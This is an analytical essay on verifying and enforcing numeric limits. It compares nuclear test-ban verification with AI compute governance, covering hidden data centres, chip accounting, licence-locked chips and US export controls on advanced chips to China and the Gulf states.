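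Repeated tests make a breach easier for the patron to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three 300-kiloton tests would have only about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all being measured at 150 kilotons or less. But repeated tests also produce false alarms. If a country holds twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be measured at 225 or more. A sensible patron would therefore judge the whole series rather than its highest reading. Averaging the readings reduces random error but not bias, which was the main problem with the American estimates.

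Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a reason to consult and not a violation. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be enough to show a probable violation.

### Better instruments

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. With that accuracy, an inspector who alleged a violation only when the measured yield exceeded 200 kilotons would wrongly accuse a country testing at 150 less than 2 percent of the time and would catch nearly every test at 300. Van der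 Vink and Paine point out that seismic methods could have done about as well if each side had told the other the true yields of a few past tests.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union invited each other's scientists to their test sites for joint experiments. In the Nevada test, the American cables reportedly gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. American officials said the test had been below the limit, and neither side objected. The readings were within the normal error of both methods, but American officials had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as likely violations.

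A protocol agreed in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and to inspect those above 35 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test on 24 October, so the United States never used these rights on a Soviet explosion.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and they disagreed about how much doubt to accept in verifying a limit of zero. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. They cut their request from about twenty visits a year to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and said any more would amount to spying.

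A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an American negotiator had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The American recalled suggesting eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets thought he had said two to four. In April 1963 President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that the two numbers reflected "two different lines of reasoning". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), also suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could visit more often in a suspicious year. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July, and the treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests.

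Neither number of inspections, three or seven, had a firm technical basis. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 3 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 percent chance with seven, so neither number is much use. If other evidence narrows the list to ten, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent. The value of an inspection therefore depended on how far intelligence could narrow the list. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls each number a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode.

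### What inspectors could check about AI

With AI, inspectors might want to know where the chips are, what a known cluster is doing, how large a training run was, and whether a test result came from the model in question. Two surveys describe methods for answering most of these questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheater is a well-funded state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

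Chips are physical objects, so their location is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could also report their location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a five-millisecond round trip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. This method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer for it.

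It is harder to check what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

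The sensors would work together with spot checks. A developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same results. If 2 percent of the recorded segments are false, rerunning 100 random segments has an 87 percent chance of exposing at least one false one. But the developer will not hand its code to a rival, so the rerun would have to take place in a small data centre that both sides trust, which nobody has built.

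To check the size of a run, inspectors would add up everything the chips did and check whether the remaining time is enough for a forbidden run. A lower cap requires more accurate accounts. At half their full speed, 10,000 H100 chips perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft agreement discussed above, would use about 2.6 percent of that. If the accounts are off by 5 percent, a developer could hide nearly two such runs in the error. The same cluster could not exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even without inspection.

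The errors in such accounts would also be partly systematic. To estimate how much computation a cluster has done from its power use, inspectors must know how efficiently it runs, just as seismologists had to know the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to estimate the size of an explosion. Inspectors could calibrate their sensors by running a job of known size. The rock at a test site stays the same, but a developer can change its methods after the calibration, or design a job to look like something else.

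Scher and Thiergart's most promising alternative avoids much of this measurement. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links would be fast enough for the text users send and receive, but too slow for the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would check the wiring rather than the chips' computations, and would not need to see any code.

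To authenticate an evaluation, a developer could run the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and show that the model there is the same one it trained or deployed. This would prove which model was tested, but not that the test was good. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluation is still young and that existing chips may not resist attack by a state.

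| What inspectors check | Available with little preparation | Needs development | Limits it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Chips that report their location securely | No undeclared data centre; a cap on chips |
| Use of a declared cluster | Interviews and whistleblowers | Secure chip records, data taps, trusted sites for reruns | Bans on certain kinds of training or use |
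| Size of a training run | Switching chips off under inspection | Precise accounts; limits on links between chips | A cap on FLOP |
| Authenticity of an evaluation | Tests with inspectors present | Chips that resist attack by a state | Limits on capability, if the test is sound |

Most of the methods in the third column are not ready yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, although one kind of secure device attached to existing chips might take less than two years. They thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to cheating until research progresses substantially. The human layers are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks staff for their loyalty.

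### Finding a hidden cluster

None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as the permitted amount of compute falls. As a last resort, governments can perform the first task by switching off a monitored site. They can perform the second by halting production, which is possible because only a few firms make the essential parts.

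A hidden site becomes hard to find below about 10,000 H100s. At that size it draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks unusual on a small building. In one open-source study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

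Combining these sizes with the speeds above shows how much the height of a cap matters.

| Hidden cluster | Signs visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling like a hospital's | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling plant, 10 megawatts | 2 days | 8 months |
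| 100,000 H100s | About 100 megawatts | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

A patron enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP mainly has to find sites that satellites can see, but at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it has to find computing equipment that could fit in shipping containers.

A government that deliberately hides a site can avoid detection better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Records of who bought the chips set a rough limit on how many could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can find sites as small as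 10,000 H100s rests on a single study that used public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

### Watching a rival without its consent

Some of the sharpest disagreement about detection comes from a debate over sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. This is a threat to attack, not to withdraw support, so only the debate's claims about detection apply to patrons and clients.

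The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised four problems. Agencies that watch chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms. A breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to respond. The work may be spread over many laboratories, some of them unwatched. The intensive spying needed to keep up could itself cause a crisis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the lines in the proposal were unclear and that states could not monitor them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that big AI projects are hard to keep secret because they need huge data centres, employ many people and can be hacked by spies.

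Both sides could be right, because they are describing different breaches. Spies can probably discover that a large project exists, but they would find it much harder to learn whether it has trained at 0.9 or 1.1 times a limit, or whether a new algorithm has made the limit obsolete. A patron has some advantages over a rival. It may have sold the client its chips, which reduces the problem of scattered laboratories, and it can demand inspections as a condition of further sales instead of relying on spies. These advantages do not remove Arnold's first two problems.

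### What inspection gives away

Khrushchev's complaint about spying was an example of a wider problem that Andrew Coe (one of the reviewers of Miller's book) and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a later war. An agreement is possible only if one side can safely allow as much transparency as the other needs. In 1963 Washington wanted at least seven inspections, but Moscow would accept no more than three.

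Daley argues that the problem is worse for AI because improving one part of verification can worsen another. He considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. More detailed records would give more assurance but could expose strategically valuable information. Hiding the sensitive parts leaves more doubt. Better AI tools for analysing the records help inspectors catch cheating, but also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

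Inspection exposes a client more than its patron. The patron does not have to open its own data centres, so it has less to lose than a party to a mutual agreement. The client has to open its data centres to the country that supplies its chips and whose companies may compete with its own. Chips that prove compliance without revealing the client's work would help, but the client would have to trust that the supplier had not built in a way to spy on it.

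Panda and McKeon, the nuclear specialists who criticised loose borrowing from arms control, think that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. They see the main obstacles to nuclear verification as having been political, though technology has also set limits. The 1988 congressional study of nuclear testing similarly argued that verification is never perfect, and that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept.

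The inequality supports them up to a point. Suppose again that a breach is worth 20 to the client, that the patron's support is worth 100 and that the patron would act on half of the breaches it detects. If the patron never punishes a client that complied, it needs to detect only four breaches in ten to deter the client. If its support is worth 200, it needs to detect only two in ten. Quite poor inspections can therefore deter a very dependent client, provided that false alarms are rare. This is less reassuring to a government that expects a single missed breach to be catastrophic, because a client may still breach the limit if it miscalculates or values the breach more than the patron thinks.

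### Compared with a secret bomb programme

A large AI project is easier to detect than a secret enrichment plant. Efficient centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, so a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs only about 30 kilowatts to run them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses more than 300 times as much power. Advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, unlike the parts for Pakistan's plant. A breach of a high compute cap, a very large undeclared data centre or a large diversion of new chips should therefore be easier for a patron to detect than the enrichment plants Iraq hid before 1991.

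A small cluster is about as hard to find as a small centrifuge plant, and a breach inside a declared data centre may be harder to find than either. Enriching uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall and analyse years later, whereas a training run may leave no physical trace once its owner has deleted the records. Nuclear inspectors also look for missing material, but copying a trained model onto a few portable drives leaves the original in place. Improved algorithms, forbidden uses and work divided into pieces below the limit are also hard to observe from outside.

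So premise 4 is wrong about the largest breaches but right about many others, including most breaches of a low cap. An AI breach can also happen much faster than a nuclear one. A bomb programme usually takes years, which gives a patron several chances to notice it, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a weekend. To act before such a run, a patron would have to treat the hidden building itself as the breach.

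## Whether chip supply can be withdrawn by degrees

A patron that supplies AI chips can respond to a small breach by withholding a few of them. Premise 5 assumes instead that the patron can only impose a full cutoff, which would harm the patron too much to use over a minor breach. If the patron can match each penalty to the size of the breach, the client gains much less from a series of small violations.

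### What a patron can hold back in part

| Support | Smallest practical cut | What the client still has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Defence guarantee | None that both sides could measure | A promise it trusts less |
| Troops | A battalion or a squadron | The remaining troops |
| Loans | One instalment | Whatever it has already built |
| Arms | One shipment | Its existing weapons, until spare parts run out |
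| Reactor fuel | One shipment | The fuel in its reactors, for a year or two |
| Chips | A single chip | All its existing chips, for years |
| Chips with a renewable licence | A single chip | Only the chips whose licences the patron renews |

Washington could also withdraw, by degrees, most of the support it gave its nuclear clients. It could delay one loan to South Korea without changing the alliance. Troops can be withdrawn gradually too, but removing some of them can make a client doubt the whole guarantee, as South Korea did after 1971.

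*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares controlling AI chips with controlling uranium. The comparison works for the first sale but less well afterwards, because a reactor uses up its fuel and its owner has to keep buying more, while a chip works for years after it is bought.

### A tenth of one delivery

A partner country might have 100,000 chips and expect 25,000 more each quarter. If it committed a minor breach, the patron could withhold a tenth of the next delivery, or 2,500 chips, which equals 2.5 percent of the partner's existing stock. The patron wouldn't have to move troops or end a treaty. An official would approve 22,500 chips instead of 25,000, and the partner, which knows the schedule, could see that it had been penalised and by how much.

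The patron may lose very little by withholding chips. Suppose it withholds 2,500 chips that are worth $50,000 each to the partner and sell for $30,000 each, of which $20,000 is the seller's profit. The seller loses nothing if other buyers are waiting to take the chips, and $50 million in profit if there are none.

The partner also loses $50 million, because it misses out on chips worth $125 million to it but keeps the $75 million it would have paid for them. Refusing a sale is a weaker penalty than withdrawing aid of the same value, because the client loses only the difference between the value of the goods and their price, rather than the full value.

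If the patron detects half of such breaches and always responds, the partner's expected loss is $25 million, which deters only breaches worth less than that. If the patron only delays the 2,500 chips by a quarter, the partner loses about a twentieth of their value over a five-year life, or roughly $6 million. Allowing for the chance of detection, the expected loss is $3 million. The penalty also doesn't disable the partner, whose 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's training ceiling within hours even without another 2,500.

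The patron can withhold more, of course. The table uses the same prices and the same even chance of detection.

| Chips withheld | Stock after one delivery | Stock after a year | Deters breaches worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 | 200,000 | Nothing |
| A tenth of one delivery | 122,500 | 197,500 | $25 million |
| A tenth of each delivery for a year | 122,500 | 190,000 | $100 million |
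| Half of each delivery for a year | 112,500 | 150,000 | $500 million |
| Every delivery for a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1 billion |

As with small cuts in aid, the figures in the last column are probably too high for the mildest penalties. Still, the patron has a penalty for most sizes of breach, which answers much of premise 5. It has more trouble with a breach that the partner values very highly, because even a complete cutoff leaves the partner with its original 100,000 chips, and it takes a year before the partner has half as many chips as it would have had without the cutoff.

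### Chips already delivered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, said in licensing guidance that legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice" (BIS, 2026). It could have ordered them to stop, but it cannot switch off chips abroad to enforce such an order.

Each delivery therefore weakens the threat to withhold the next one. In the example, 25,000 chips are a quarter of the partner's stock at the start of the year and an eighth of it at the end. Better chips partly offset this. If the next generation is twice as fast, 25,000 new chips do the work of 50,000 old ones, and a partner that wants to keep up with its competitors needs them. The patron has least leverage over a partner that wants to finish one forbidden project and already has enough chips for it.

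A partner can also seek another supplier. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*, American rules effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in late 2023. Chinese companies then offered both countries AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

Smugglers also supply chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each H100 and its cooling use about a kilowatt, that equals about 1.5 million H100s. A partner replacing 2,500 chips would need less than 0.2 percent of that number. A small shortfall is much easier to make up than a large one, so smuggling and rental weaken mild penalties the most.

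Withholding chips also costs the patron's government money when it takes a share of the revenue from chip sales. In August 2025, President Trump allowed chipmakers to sell some less advanced chips to China if they gave the government such a share, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A patron would have much more leverage if chips stopped working without its continued permission. In one of several designs Ansari describes, each chip leaves the factory with a usage allowance, and every authorised computation reduces it. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and the owner requests a new licence. The issuer signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the random number changes each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

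The circuits would take up little room. One proposal puts 10,000 separate security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of less than half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block is physically exposed, but an owner would have to defeat the blocks across the whole chip to remove the lock. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but can fail all at once. The cheapest option would adapt the counters that H100s already use to track their operations. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and software can access them.

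Such licences would turn a stock of chips into a continuing supply. Suppose all of the partner's 100,000 chips needed licences, and the patron declined to renew a tenth of them. The partner would immediately lose 10 percent of its computing power. Because it had already paid for the idle chips, it would also lose their full value, which is $25 million a quarter if each chip costs $50,000 and lasts five years. The seller would not lose a sale. The patron could also reactivate the chips the same day, which makes its assurance easier to believe.

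No working prototype of this hardware exists. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread enough. Meanwhile, the partner would keep receiving 25,000 ordinary chips a quarter, and would own between 250,000 and 500,000 of them before the first licensed chip arrived.

Buyers may not accept the lock either. A government could reasonably fear that the patron would use the lock in a tariff dispute, which would raise *r*, the risk of losing support despite complying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in one of its chips, and the company publicly denied that its chips had kill switches. If buyers have a second supplier, even one with slower chips, a lock gives them a reason to buy from that supplier, and *L* falls.

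A patron can get some of the same leverage now by renting out chips instead of selling them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a plan to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 200,000 would go to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Those companies can close a customer's account without special hardware, at least while the host government lets them run the building. But they would lose the customer's payments, so the patron's own industry would bear part of the penalty.

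### Chips built just below the limit

The United States has enforced numerical limits on chips for four years, mostly against China. Under its rules, a chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within weeks the company was offering China the A800, which calculated just as fast but whose links ran at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to make better use of the slower links.

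A year later Washington revised the limits to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported. The new rule dropped the test of link speed and added a lower band of restrictions, starting at a score of 2,400 for most data centre chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. The H20 calculates much more slowly than an H100 but reads its memory faster, which suits it to running a trained model. The government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, but relented that summer.

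| Rule | Limit | Chips just below it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A score of 4,800, combined with links of 600 GB a second | A800 and H800, with links of 400 GB a second |
| October 2023 | A score of 2,400 for most data centre chips | H20, with a score of 2,368 |
| January 2026 | A score of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB a second | AMD's MI325X, with a score of about 20,900 |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews licences for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials will now consider licences case by case for chips below both limits, instead of presuming they will refuse. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company can't design a new chip to qualify. This time, the government seems to have chosen the limits to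 fit existing products.

The rule also bars a seller from shipping more of a chip to China than half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. Because the limit is a share, it rises and falls with American sales and doesn't need constant revision. Before export, an American laboratory with no ties to the seller must test a sample from each shipment. In November 2026, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported that Washington had approved some sales.

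This history is good evidence about sellers. Nvidia treated arbitrary numbers as firm limits and designed its products right up to them. It didn't need to breach the limits by small steps, because they were incomplete in Altman's sense and left it a lawful way to sell a useful chip. We can learn little about clients from this history, because Nvidia is an American company that faces prosecution if it breaks the rules, and China was not holding back its AI work in return for chips. Washington was trying to deny China a capability, and a buyer that can't get chips whatever it does has no reason to restrain itself.

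### Conditions on buyers

The Gulf states are closer to being clients. The 2023 restrictions on them reflected American fears that chips would reach China through the region's ties to Chinese firms. That December G42, the UAE's leading AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese equipment, and within months it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Giving up Chinese equipment resembles Taiwan giving up its reprocessing laboratory, since a company either uses such equipment or doesn't. It also made G42 more dependent on American suppliers. But Washington was offering access that G42 did not yet have, and its demand was about G42's business partners, not how powerful G42's AI could be.

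In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set numerical limits on chip imports for most of the world. Close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and twice that if their governments signed a security agreement with Washington. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how individual companies could also have earned larger allowances by accepting security conditions. The rule would have tested graduated rewards and penalties, but the Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it.

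Individual deals replaced the quotas. Two days after the rule was withdrawn, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 would receive far more computing power than the quotas would have allowed.

| Arrangement | Chips | Conditions on the buyer |
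|---|---|---|
| G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | Security and reporting requirements |
| UAE, July 2026 | No stated maximum for approved buyers | For G42 and its affiliate Core42, becoming American companies or applying again by 6 April 2027 |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Controls on physical and remote access, and checks on customers |

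BIS monitors compliance with all three and keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the 2025 requirements "rigorous" but did not spell them out in its announcement, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing them. As far as the published terms show, none of the deals limits the size or capabilities of the models the buyer may train. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the Gulf projects still needed formal oversight mechanisms.

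The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and Core42 import chips without individual licences, but their approval expires automatically in April 2027 unless BIS acts. Aid to Pakistan also depended on an official acting to continue it. A president had to sign a certificate each year, and presidents kept signing until one declined. Letting the G42 and Core42 approval lapse would do less damage, because it covers two companies instead of a whole alliance.

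Washington may still be reluctant to let it lapse. In the same notice, the government credits the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the looser controls to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. Pakistan's importance to Washington gave it the same kind of protection during the war in Afghanistan.

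Neither the July rule nor the Qatar announcement mentions any chips that Washington withheld because a buyer broke its conditions. This is only weak evidence that Washington never did so, and the buyers may have had few conditions to break. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls on the UAE.

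The clearest American threat to withhold future chips over the use of existing ones is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centre operators anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence is now required to supply restricted chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

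The limit is arbitrary, and BIS expected operators to split up their services to stay below it, so it counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators to check whether BIS would count their sites together, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the rule. So the threat of losing future chips seems to change how companies behave under a graded limit, even before BIS has punished anyone. Some may be giving up business that the rule allows because they are unsure how BIS will apply it. Until the deadline for existing services on 17 February 2027, nobody can tell whether BIS would withhold chips from an operator only slightly above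 the limit.
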